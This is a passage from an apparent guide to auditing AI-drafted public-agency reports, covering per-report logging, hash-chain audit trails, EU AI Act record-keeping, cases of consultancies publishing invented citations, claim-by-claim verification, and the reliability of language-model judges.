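The checks don't test the forecast either. Kim and Hwang's chosen forecaster missed 11 of the 25 extreme cases, and a report on any of those 11 could have repeated the low forecast accurately and passed. The agency should compare its old forecasts with what happened and put the result in the contract. A director could then see how many past projects with a forecast risk of around 36% finished late.

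Facts that have no field are the hardest to handle. The inspector's note about the north abutment has no field in the bridge project's contract, and the instructions forbid the model to add anything. A model without a contract might have mentioned the note, so the restriction that keeps the model from inventing facts can also remove a useful warning. Changes in the rules can be lost in the same way. The Korean ministry tightened its LTV limits in 2023, which may make accident rates from before and after the change hard to compare, but none of the eight fields records a change of policy.

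The agency can reduce this problem by asking a model, before drafting begins, to list anything important in the records that has no field. An officer checks each item against the record and decides whether to add it to the contract under her own name. If officers keep adding the same kind of fact, the agency should create a field for it.

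## Keeping records that let a report be reconstructed

Suppose that in April a director moves money because the project report put spending on the bridge at 62% of its budget. In late October she learns that spending had already reached 70% in March, and she asks the audit unit how the report came to give the lower figure. The evidence contract names a ledger extract as the source of the figure, but it doesn't show whether the invoice was missing from the extract, whether any check failed, or who signed the page. By October the ledger has changed and the provider may have replaced the model, so the audit unit can answer her only from records that the agency saved in April.

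### What to record for one report

Each item in the record should answer a question that someone may ask later:

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Which model wrote the draft, and which other reports did it write? |
| Settings, such as temperature | How much could chance have changed the wording? |
| Prompt template and its version | What standing instructions did the model receive? |
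| Input data | Which figures were in the ledger and the schedule that day? |
| Retrieved passages | Which parts of the inspection notes reached the model? |
| Tool calls and their results | Which numbers did software calculate, and from what? |
| Raw output | What did the model write before anyone changed it? |
| Failed checks | Which errors did software catch, and what happened next? |
| Human edits | Which words are the officer's? |
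| Approver and reasons | Who took responsibility, and on what grounds? |

For the bridge report, the record might look like this, with codes such as L-2207 pointing to saved copies:

```
report:           bridge repair, position at 31 March 2026
drafted:          2026-04-02 10:14:07 +02:00
model:            drafter-4, version 2026-02-11
settings:         temperature 0.3, output limit 900 tokens
prompt template:  project report, version 12
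input data:       ledger extract (L-2207), schedule (S-0918), permit file (P-0344)
retrieved:        inspection note of 24 February, paragraph 3 (N-1182)
tool calls:       3,100,000 / 5,000,000 = 62%
                  delay forecast = 36%
                  rule list, version 2 = "at risk"
raw output:       draft 1 (D-4410), draft 2 (D-4411)
failed checks:    draft 1: spending 26%, contract 62%; new draft requested
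human edits:      deleted "The contractor finished the foundations in March"
approved by:      project officer 31, 2026-04-02 11:02:40 +02:00
reasons:          figures match ledger; no record supports deleted sentence
```

The audit unit can now answer the director. It opens copy L-2207 and finds that an invoice for 0.4 million is missing. The software took the right numbers from the ledger and divided them, but the ledger was incomplete. A better language model wouldn't have helped, so the agency needs to fix how invoices reach the ledger.

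The agency has to save the ledger extract, because a link to the live ledger would show the auditor October's figures. It has to save the raw output before the officer starts editing, or nobody can later tell her sentences from the model's. It should also keep the drafts that failed, so that it can find out if the model gets the spending wrong in, say, one first draft out of twelve. If the provider returns the model's stated reasoning, that is worth saving too, although it may leave out what influenced the draft.

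### Replaying and reconstructing

Reconstructing a report doesn't require replaying it, which would mean running the same steps again and getting the same text.

An auditor can rerun every step that ordinary software performed. Dividing 3.1 million by 5.0 million gives 62% every time, and version 2 of the rule list always turns the same inputs into "at risk". But a hosted language model can give different text for identical requests even at temperature zero, as the Feynman experiment showed, and once the provider withdraws the version that wrote the draft, the agency can't run it at all. At that point an auditor can at most reconstruct the model's step.

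An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could get closer to an exact replay. It would have to keep the weights, the software and the same kind of hardware, and accept slower computation to stop batching from affecting the output. This is probably not worth the trouble for one-page project reports, since a perfect replay would only produce the same 62% again.

If an auditor could rerun the model and get exactly the same draft, she could check the log without relying on whoever kept it. With a hosted model, she can't do this, so the saved draft is the only evidence of what the model wrote. Software therefore has to save the draft when the model produces it, and the agency needs a way to show that nobody has changed it since.

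### An audit trail for the whole system

The cause of an error may be months older than the report. Suppose version 12 of the prompt template dropped an instruction to mention unentered invoices. The bridge report's record identifies the template only as "version 12". The auditor needs a record of the system's history to find out who changed the template, why, and whether anyone tested the change.

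*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, explains how to build an audit trail. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank needs to know which version was live, which prompts and settings it used, and who had approved them. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

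The proposed trail follows a model through its whole life, starting with its training data. The agency can't record that part, but it can record everything after it:

- **Selection:** which model the agency chose, under what licence, for what uses, and who owns the decision.
- **Adaptation and testing:** each version of the prompt template, the retrieval settings and the safety rules, with the test results that people relied on when they approved it.
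- **Deployment:** what went live, when, for which users, and who can reverse it.
- **Operation:** recurring checks, complaints, incidents, fixes, and changes the provider makes.

Ojewale and colleagues say human decisions must have their own entries, on the same timeline as the technical events. They define three kinds of entry. An approval authorises something, such as a new model version. A risk waiver allows a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed statement, such as one confirming that the tests were complete. Each entry lists the person responsible, the reasons, the scope, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

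Suppose the provider releases a new version before the audit unit has finished running its fixed test bundles, and the head of reporting grants a 30-day waiver to use it on projects worth less than 1 million. If nobody recorded the waiver, an auditor who later found the untested version in use couldn't tell whether someone had accepted the risk or nobody had noticed it.

The architecture has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters send a structured entry for each event, such as a draft, a failed check or a change of settings. Every entry identifies the model, data and deployment, so an auditor can connect a draft in April to a template approved in February. The store layer adds each entry to the end of the trail and protects it against later changes. The use layer lets auditors verify and filter the trail, export part of it as evidence,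 and compare two versions of the system. It can also log who looked at what.

An institution can add requirements to this common format. For a risky system, it might require approval before every deployment, and a program could then search the trail for deployments without prior approval.

Organisations that won't share their logs could still publish signed references to them. The agency's provider might publish the identifier of each model version with a fingerprint of its files. This would help the agency confirm, without seeing any trade secrets, that all its April drafts came from the same version. But this needs the provider's cooperation, which a small customer has little power to demand.

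#### What the implementation showed

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library. It has emitters for training runs, data sets and live services, and a command-line tool that managers can use to record approvals, waivers and attestations. Everything goes into one file, which a short program can verify. Attaching the library to a standard training script takes a few lines of code.

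This shows little more than that the parts fit together. The paper calls the overhead modest but gives no measurements of speed or storage. It reports no trial in a working organisation, and no test of whether the trail helps auditors answer questions faster or more accurately. The bank case and a similar one about hospital notes are scenarios that the researchers reasoned through. The researchers themselves call for field studies.

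The library would also need changes before the agency could use it. For live services, it records hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the text) of the requests and responses, along with an optional short preview. The agency could use a hash to confirm that a saved draft is the original, but not to recover a lost draft. It would have to keep the full texts in a separate store with tighter access, as the paper recommends where privacy matters.

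Even a complete trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. If a new template was introduced on Monday and wrong figures appeared on Tuesday, the auditor has good reason to suspect the template, but she still has to rerun some bundles with the old template to find out whether the new one caused the errors.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

The library protects its file with a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a value of fixed length, and a small change in the text gives a completely different value. In a chain, the software calculates the value for each entry from the entry's content, $x_i$, together with the previous entry's value:

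$$h_i = H(x_i, h_{i-1})$$

Readers can work out a toy version by hand. Each new value is the remainder after multiplying the previous value by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and dividing by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value of 1. The first entry in the bridge report's log is the 62% from the ledger, so its value is 7 × 1 + 62, or 69. The second entry is the 36% risk of delay, and 7 × 69 + 36 is 519, which leaves a remainder of 34. The third entry is the number of edits the officer made, 1, so its value is 45.

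Now suppose that in October someone changes the 62 to 70, to make it look as though the agency had reported the true spending all along:

| Entry | Original content | Original value | Changed content | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending | 62 | 69 | 70 | 77 |
| 2. Risk of delay | 36 | 34 | 36 | 90 |
| 3. Officer's edits | 1 | 45 | 1 | 49 |

The auditor's program recalculates the first value, gets 77, and finds 69 in the file. If the person also replaced 69 with 77, the first entry passes but the second fails, because the program gets 90 and the file has 34. To hide one change, the person has to rewrite every value after it.

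The toy formula is easy to cheat, since changing 62 to 159 leaves every value unchanged. The library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with about $10^{77}$ possible values, and nobody has publicly shown a way to find two texts with the same value.

#### What the chain can't show

The chain can reveal only changes made after an entry was written, so it would protect the false 62% just as well as a true figure. It also can't reveal what nobody logged. If the contractor told the officer about the invoice by telephone and she made no note of it, the chain will still be intact.

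A more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the whole file can recalculate the chain. If they change 62 to 70 and then write in the recalculated values 77, 90 and 49, the log passes every check. The agency can prevent this by sending the latest value to someone outside its control as soon as the report is finished. If the national archive received 45 in April, a chain that now ends in 49 is clearly not the original. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services, along with digital signatures from each writer. Signatures help only if the person who runs the log doesn't also hold the other writers' keys.

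The last entries need the same protection. If someone deletes the officer's entry, the remaining values are 69 and 34, which form a valid chain. Replaying a plain chain can reveal only entries missing from the middle, although the paper claims that it confirms nobody has truncated the log. To detect entries missing from the end, the auditor needs the latest value, or at least the number of entries, from another source. If the agency lodges a value every night, someone could still rewrite that day's entries before then, so it should lodge values more often for very important reports.

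### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These systems must technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market, and monitoring of the system's operation by the organisation that uses it.

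Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), those systems must record when each use began and ended, which reference database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't list prompt templates, raw outputs or human edits.

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

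None of these duties applies yet, because the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

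Many institutional reports, probably including the agency's, will remain outside these rules even then, because drafting them is not a high-risk use. Six months would be too short for the agency anyway. The director asked in late October about a report from 2 April, and an agency that kept its logs for exactly six months would already have deleted them. The agency should keep its logs for as long as someone might reasonably dispute a decision based on the report, which for a bridge could be years.

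Complying with Article 12 may also take more than a standard technical log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors aren't enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody actually exercised. The bridge record can't rule out the last of these. It shows that officer 31 approved the report at 11:02, but it contains only her word that she compared the figures with the ledger.

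### The standard for AI logs

Standards bodies are developing ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, to supply detail that the law leaves out. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so ISO may have since published the standard or may only have planned to publish it in 2026.

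Following the ISO document won't automatically satisfy the AI Act. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under the Act and refers to the ISO document, but it did not go out for comment until 28 May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will review such standards after publication. Only those it lists in the EU's Official Journal give a company a presumption of compliance with the law.

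The November 2025 draft, sampled at length in iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, is still a useful checklist, although the final text may differ. It groups the events that should trigger a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It requires organisations to choose among these events according to risk, explain their choices in writing, and specify what the system does when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. The agency should decide this in advance, and the sensible rule is that no report goes out without a record.

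According to the draft, nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The agency should expect to add log fields after its first few audits. Questions that auditors couldn't answer are a better reason to add fields than guesses made before launch.

### What the records cost

Storage is the smallest cost. If the saved copies for one report take up 3 megabytes, 6,000 reports a year need 18 gigabytes. Twenty site photographs of 5 megabytes each would add 100 megabytes per report, or 600 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store.

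Reading the log takes much more work. If each report produces 25 entries, the agency gets 150,000 entries a year. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. Programs therefore have to do most of the reading. They can pass the auditor only the reports that went out after a failed check without a new draft, or the templates that changed without an approval.

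Inspection notes name workers, and the log connects every decision to an officer. Data protection law may require the agency to delete some of this personal data, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal text in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. When the agency deletes the text, the hash remains and the chain still passes verification. Someone could still hash a list of likely names and see which one matches, so the software should add a long random number to the text before hashing it and delete that number along with the text.

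The log also puts contractors' prices, disputes and officers' remarks in one place, which makes it a target for leaks and theft. VDE reports that the draft ISO standard lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. It also says that organisations should keep long-term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes. This conflicts with the director's interest in old reports, and the agency will have to decide how long to keep each kind of record.

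To find out whether officer 31 checked the ledger, the agency could log which files she opened and for how long. But Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for watching workers. A reasonable compromise is to record whether an officer opened the source for a flagged claim, without timing her or counting her keystrokes.

### Scoring auditability from a conversation

An agency with thousands of records to manage would like a single number for how auditable each report is. *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) tries to produce one from the conversation between a person and a language model. The name is modelled on "bibliography" because a report would come with an account of the conversation behind it, as a book comes with a list of its sources.

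Nineteen engineering students supplied conversations from their final-year projects, which covered tasks such as writing reports, drawing diagrams and fixing code. An OpenAI model scored each conversation out of 100 on several measures. The average was 72.8 for auditability and 77.1 for how easily someone could trace the final product to the conversation.

The individual scores are less reassuring. Three of the conversations were one turn long. Two of them, a debugging specification and a technical design specification, scored 90 for auditability, the highest in the study. The third, a guide to a procedure, scored 10. The longest conversation had 106 turns and scored 72. A one-turn conversation contains no corrections or revisions for an auditor to follow, so the reason for the two 90s is unclear. The quality of the request doesn't explain why the third conversation scored so much lower,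 because all three scored between 85 and 95 on that measure.

Bousmah acknowledges that nobody compared the scores with human experts' judgement, and that a conversation doesn't show deleted messages, other tools or edits made elsewhere. The paper also reports no repeat runs, so a second reading by the same model might have changed the 10 or the 90s. For now these scores are one model's impressions, and an agency shouldn't use them to decide which reports need an audit.

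The main problem is that a conversation is only part of the evidence, and better scoring wouldn't solve that. An auditor of the bridge report also needs the ledger extract, the rule list and the officer's approval, any of which may be missing from the conversation. A model that read only the conversation could score it highly even if the agency had lost the ledger extract.

The agency can test its records more directly by picking 30 reports at random, giving their records to an auditor who didn't work on them, and asking her the ten questions in the table at the start of this section about each report. If she answers 276 of the 300 correctly, the agency has a score of 92% and a list of the 24 she missed, which it can use to decide what to fix. If 19 of those are about human edits, officers are probably changing drafts in a program that the log doesn't cover.

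## Checking the claims and sources in a finished report

Good records let the agency's audit unit trace a claim to the ledger extract behind it, but someone still has to open the extract and check the claim against it. In 2025 and 2026, several public bodies and consulting firms published reports that cited books and articles that did not exist. In most cases, a reader could have discovered this by looking up the source.

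### Reports with invented sources

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, credited Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote and cited an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't appear to exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

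Deloitte explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance (2025). Its staff had given AI tools the complete source list and told them to complete and format the draft citations. Reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors but missed others. They could have found the invented books by comparing the finished reference list with the original source list. The error about Carney's article was harder to spot because the journal and issue were right, so a reviewer would have had to open that issue to see the real title. The staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and the published version contained errors that a reviewer could have found by comparing it with the judgment. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and accepted that its staff hadn't followed appropriate review processes.

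Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost the province nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four false citations. One was to a study of whether paying rural nurses to stay saves money. Martha MacLeod, whom the report named as a co-author, replied that her team had never done such an analysis and never had the financial data for it. Emailing her before publication would have revealed the error. Another citation linked to a page on a real journal's website, but the article there was about something else. Software that only tests whether links work would have missed this, so someone has to compare the page with the citation.

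A link test would have caught many of the errors at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to figures from Der Spiegel in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one ENISA report were wrong. Researchers became suspicious when they clicked on dead links. A dead link doesn't prove that a source is invented, because websites move their pages. But one supposed Microsoft address used the name "APT29" for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Someone who checked ten footnotes at random would have had a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong, so it is better to have a program test every link.

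South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy on 26 April 2026, 16 days after his department published it, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) had found that at least six of the draft's 67 references were made up. One cited an "AI Policy Journal", but News24 found no evidence that it exists. Others gave volume and page numbers in real journals. The reporters looked for the articles and wrote to the journals' editors, two of whom confirmed that they had never published them.

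The South African department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that didn't affect the policy's substance, and Deloitte stood by its recommendations in both countries. An invented source leaves a claim without evidence, though the claim may still be true. One of the false Canadian citations was given for the claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic, which hardly anyone would dispute. But the claim that retention payments save money isn't obvious, and a government that relies on it needs a real study.

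Three more of the large accounting and consulting firms had to correct or withdraw reports in 2026:

- **EY Canada** published a report on fraud in loyalty schemes. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* gives the number of invented citations as 16 out of 27. The Indian Express reports that they included a nonexistent study by the consultancy McKinsey. Searching for the titles would have exposed them.
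- **KPMG** published a report on AI and customer service with 45 citations, only five of which accurately pointed to real sources. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, it also made false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators used AI. All four disputed the claims, so KPMG could have found the errors by asking them.
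- **PwC Middle East** published four reports with faulty footnotes, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. One footnote for a PwC survey of chief executives led to a news story that didn't mention the survey. Reading the story would have been enough to notice.

GPTZero, which investigated all three firms, sells software that detects AI-written text, and its *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how investigators used the company's own citation checker. GPTZero therefore benefits commercially from finding such cases, so its counts need checking too. The main findings are credible because the Financial Times verified those about KPMG and PwC, and EY and KPMG withdrew their reports. The details are less certain. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes the other 40 KPMG titles as fake, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026)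 mentions citations with "flawed details", which could include real sources with the wrong title. The database also notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how much KPMG used it.

### Checking one claim at a time

An auditor could have found all of these errors with the same procedure:

1. **Split the report into claims.** "The project has spent 3.1 million and is two months late" contains two claims, and one may be true while the other is false. Each claim should make sense by itself, so "it is late" becomes "the bridge repair is late".
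2. **Confirm that each source exists.** The auditor should look for it in the publisher's catalogue or the journal's table of contents, and compare the author, title and date. She shouldn't rely on the link in the report.
3. **Confirm that the source supports the claim.** She finds the passage and checks that it is about the same thing, for the same period and in the same units. She also checks that the report hasn't turned "may" into "does".
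4. **Recompute the numbers.** This includes totals, percentages and differences.
5. **Look for omissions.** She reads the records and lists what a director would need to know, preferably before she reads the report, and then looks for each item in it.
6. **Record a verdict.** A claim is "supported" if she has seen evidence that backs it, "contradicted" if the evidence shows otherwise, and "not verifiable" if she can't find enough evidence either way. She notes the passage or calculation behind each verdict so that someone else can repeat the check.

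In the third step, the auditor also has to find out where a source got its information. For example, news accounts disagree about how much Deloitte refunded in Australia. iAfrica reports that Deloitte repaid $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged, and The Independent also gives the refund as US$290,000. But on 8 September 2025 Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. A spokesperson for the department later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value.

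The larger figure, $290,000, is probably the price of the whole contract in US dollars, since A$440,000 was worth roughly that much. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) gives $290,000 as the price of the report, not the refund. An auditor who accepted any figure that two news sites reported would have marked the wrong refund amount as supported.

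#### A paragraph from the bridge report

Suppose a draft of the agency's bridge report contains this paragraph:

> By 31 March the project had spent 62% of its 5.0 million budget, leaving 2.1 million. The permit is still missing. According to a 2022 journal article, missing permits delay bridge repairs by four months on average. The contractor expects to make up the lost time by August.

The auditor splits it into seven claims:

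| Claim | What the auditor does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The project has spent 62% of its 5.0 million budget | Divides the ledger's 3.1 million by 5.0 million | Supported |
| 2.1 million is left | Subtracts 3.1 million from 5.0 million and gets 1.9 million | Contradicted |
| The permit is missing | Opens the permit file and asks the office that issues permits | Supported |
| The article exists | Finds it in the journal's table of contents | Supported |
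| The article gives an average delay of four months for bridge repairs | Reads it and finds that the four months applies to new roads | Contradicted |
| Missing permits delay bridge repairs by four months on average | Looks for other evidence and finds none | Not verifiable |
| The contractor expects to make up the lost time by August | Searches the schedule and the correspondence and finds nothing | Not verifiable |

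The officer needs to check three things about the sentence on the journal article: whether the article exists, whether it contains the figure for bridges, and whether that figure is right. The article exists but doesn't contain the figure, so she would miss the problem if she checked only that the article was real. The figure could still be right, but she should delete the sentence unless she finds a better source. She can ask the contractor about August and correct the 2.1 million herself.

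The verdict on the first claim is wrong because the ledger omits the invoice for 0.4 million. If the auditor also asked the finance office for invoices missing from the ledger, she would find it and change the verdict to "contradicted". This extra question is worth the time for large sums.

The paragraph also leaves out the inspector's note that the north abutment has moved. Checking the seven claims would not reveal this omission, because all seven could be true and a director would still not know that the bridge has a structural problem.

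### Why 99% accuracy per claim is not enough

Even if the model gets 99% of its claims right, about a third of the agency's 40-claim reports will contain an error. For independent errors, the calculation is:

$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 0.33$$

That is about 2,000 reports a year. To get it down to 60 reports, or 1%, the model could make only about one error in 4,000 claims.

Errors often aren't independent, because one faulty ledger extract can make several claims in the same report false. If false claims always came four to a report, the agency's 240,000 claims would still include 2,400 false ones, but only 600 reports would be affected. The agency should count both false claims and reports with at least one false claim, because it can't reliably work out either number from the other.

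### What automated checkers do

Software can do some of the claim checking. The simplest kind searches library catalogues and journal databases for each source and compares the author, title and date with the citation. This would have helped catch most of the invented sources described above. It can also raise false alarms, because many databases leave out government papers, old books and small journals. A person should therefore check any citation the software can't find before concluding that it was invented.

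A textual entailment model can check whether a source supports a claim. It takes two short texts, such as a passage from the source and a claim from the report, and estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, it should find it highly probable that "Total payments to 31 March: 3.1 million" implies "the project had spent more than 3 million by the end of March". These models can be small enough for an agency to run on its own machines. But another program has to find the right passage first, and if it picks the wrong one, a true claim will be labelled "neither". The claim that 62% of the budget has been spent is also difficult for such a model, because checking it requires dividing one number by another.

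A language model can also act as a judge. The agency gives it the claim, the evidence and a definition of each verdict, and it writes a verdict with a reason. A judge can handle longer evidence and claims that depend on several records, but like the model that wrote the report, it can be fluent and wrong. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which judges often gave more weight to length and tone than to whether a text met its factual requirements.

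#### The Stability Trap

Shergadwala tested whether language models acting as judges give the same verdicts and reasons when they assess a text repeatedly. Four models wrote a total of 320 performance reviews and statements of career goals from invented employee profiles. The same four models then judged whether each text followed its instructions, such as staying under a word limit, mentioning certain skills or sounding motivational. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature zero.

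The verdicts hardly ever changed. On average, more than 99% of the runs agreed, whether the question was about a word limit or about tone. To measure the reasons, Shergadwala grouped matching justifications and calculated what share of the runs fell into the largest group:

| What the judge had to check | Share of runs with the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Word limit, performance reviews | 19% |
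| Word limit, career statements | 30% |
| Action-oriented vision, career statements | 35% |
| At least two listed skills, career statements | 92% |
| At least two project examples, performance reviews | 96% |

A judge might count 185 words in a text on one run and 192 on the next, and pass it both times because the limit is 200. At least one count must be wrong, even if both verdicts are right. An auditor who saw only the verdicts would have no reason to suspect a problem.

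The study measures consistency and doesn't compare the verdicts with correct answers, so a judge that passed every text would be perfectly consistent. Reasons that change between runs aren't always a fault. A judge asked whether a text is action-oriented may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both may be good examples. The four judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which were old by late 2026, so newer models may count better.

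Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code wherever code can do the check and keeping language models for questions of meaning. In the bridge paragraph, code should do the division and the subtraction, and a judge could compare the claim about permits with the journal article. The agency should also have the judge quote the passage it relied on. Software can then confirm that the passage appears in the article, which exposes invented quotations. A person still has to read the passage to check whether the judge interpreted it correctly.

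#### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose software prints 180,000 of the agency's claims directly from the evidence contract, and 600 of the other 60,000 are false. If the second model missed 15% of the false claims at random, 90 would remain in the report. But if it misread the records in the same way as the first model in 200 cases, and missed 15% of the other 400, 260 would remain.

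A report's writer and its judge can make the same error for several reasons. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread an ambiguous inspection note the same way twice. Another company's model may help catch the misreading, unless it learned from similar texts, the risk Möller raised about models that agree. If the ledger extract is incomplete, any judge needs other evidence, such as the invoices.

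Published errors can also mislead a judge that searches the web. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns in The Decoder's article that people and AI systems reuse flawed reports from well-known firms, and he calls the results "secondary hallucinations". A judge checking one of KPMG's false claims about UBS might find KPMG's own report, or an article that repeated it, and mark the claim as supported. The agency should tell the judge which sources count as evidence for each kind of claim, such as a bank's own documents for a claim about what the bank does.

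#### Testing a judge on claims that people have labelled

Before the agency relies on a judge, it should test it on claims that people have already labeled with the right verdict. Two people label each claim from the evidence without seeing the judge's answer, then settle their disagreements. The agency can use some of these claims to improve the judge's instructions, but it has to keep the rest for the final test, because the instructions may work well only on the claims used to write them.

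The test needs enough false claims to measure what share of them the judge catches. If only 1% of claims are false, a random set of 1,000 will contain about ten, which is too few. The agency should add false claims that officers found in earlier drafts. Planted errors are easier to get, but a judge may catch them more easily than the writer's real errors, some of which the judge would also make.

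Suppose the final test has 200 false claims and 800 true ones. The judge flags 170 of the false claims, or 85%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 79% to 89%. It also flags 40 of the true claims, or 5%. If it does equally well on the 60,000 claims that software doesn't print, the results for a year would be:

| | Judge flags the claim | Judge passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 510 | 90 | 600 |
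| True claims | 2,970 | 56,430 | 59,400 |
| Total | 3,480 | 56,520 | 60,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged claims would be false, so officers shouldn't assume a claim is wrong because it was flagged. But they could find 510 errors by checking the 3,480 flagged claims instead of all 60,000.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. This one judges about 95% of the claims correctly, while a useless judge that passed every claim would be right 99% of the time. The agency should look at the two error rates separately for each kind of claim, because a judge may be good at comparing a sentence with an inspection note but bad at checking dates. It should repeat the test whenever the judge or the writer changes, since a new writer may make kinds of errors that the judge wasn't tested on.

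### Why detecting AI text doesn't show whether it is true

AI detectors estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. At the agency, a language model drafts all 6,000 reports, so even a perfect detector would flag every report, whether or not it was accurate.

Going Concern received a press release whose headline called the EY report "72% AI-generated". Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the report's claims are false. The count of 16 invented citations is much more informative, because each is an error that a reader can check.

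A PwC report claimed three times in two pages that human error causes 90% of traffic accidents. It gave no source for one of these claims and different sources for the other two. Paul Esau, a researcher at GPTZero, took this as a sign of AI writing, but told the Financial Times, "This claim isn't fake".

Human writing can contain false claims too, and a report can have invented sources even if people wrote nearly all of it. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it hadn't used AI to write the health staffing plan, only to support a small number of citations. If so, a detector could have correctly classed almost all of the 526 pages as human writing even though the plan cited invented studies.

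Traces of AI use can help an auditor decide where to start. One link in a PwC footnote contained a tag that named ChatGPT. According to iAfrica, the Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker that often indicates ChatGPT, in some references of a US government report on children's health in May 2025. An auditor who finds such a trace should check that reference first and then the others, because a tool can invent a source without leaving a trace.

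## Deciding how much human review a report needs

If an officer takes two minutes to check one claim, checking all 240,000 would take 8,000 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs. The agency can avoid much of this work, because software prints many of the claims and some reports matter more than others. It still has to decide which reports people should read closely and what it can conclude about the rest.

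### The Financial Reporting Council's framework

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) treats human review as one of several controls in its guidance on generative and agentic AI, which its *AI in Audit* page dates 30 March 2026. The guidance is for the central technical teams that build AI tools, and the methods for using them, at audit firms. It is not a new auditing standard, and firms still have to meet the existing ones. The agency can use the same framework even though it isn't an audit firm.

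The FRC describes three risks. The first is a deficient output, meaning the tool produces something wrong or incomplete. The 62% figure in the bridge report is an example. Poor information, not the model, caused the error.

The second risk is that someone misuses a good output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts and summarises those sections. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations. A director would make the same mistake by reading "on track" to mean that someone had checked the quality of the work.

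The third risk is a non-compliant method. An organisation's procedures may allow people to use a tool in a way that breaks the standards the organisation has to follow, even if the output is right and everyone uses the tool as instructed. For example, if the agency's rules require an engineer's opinion before it releases a final payment, a new procedure that accepts the project report instead would break those rules, however accurate the report is.

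An officer who checks a page against its records deals mainly with the first risk. The agency has to teach directors what the labels mean to prevent misuse. Someone also has to compare the new procedure with the rules before anyone uses it, to make sure the method complies.

#### Four ways to reduce the risk of a bad output

The FRC groups the controls on deficient outputs into four categories:

| Control | What it involves | At the agency |
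|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Dividing the task into steps, choosing suitable components, setting fixed rules | Software sets the label and prints most of the facts |
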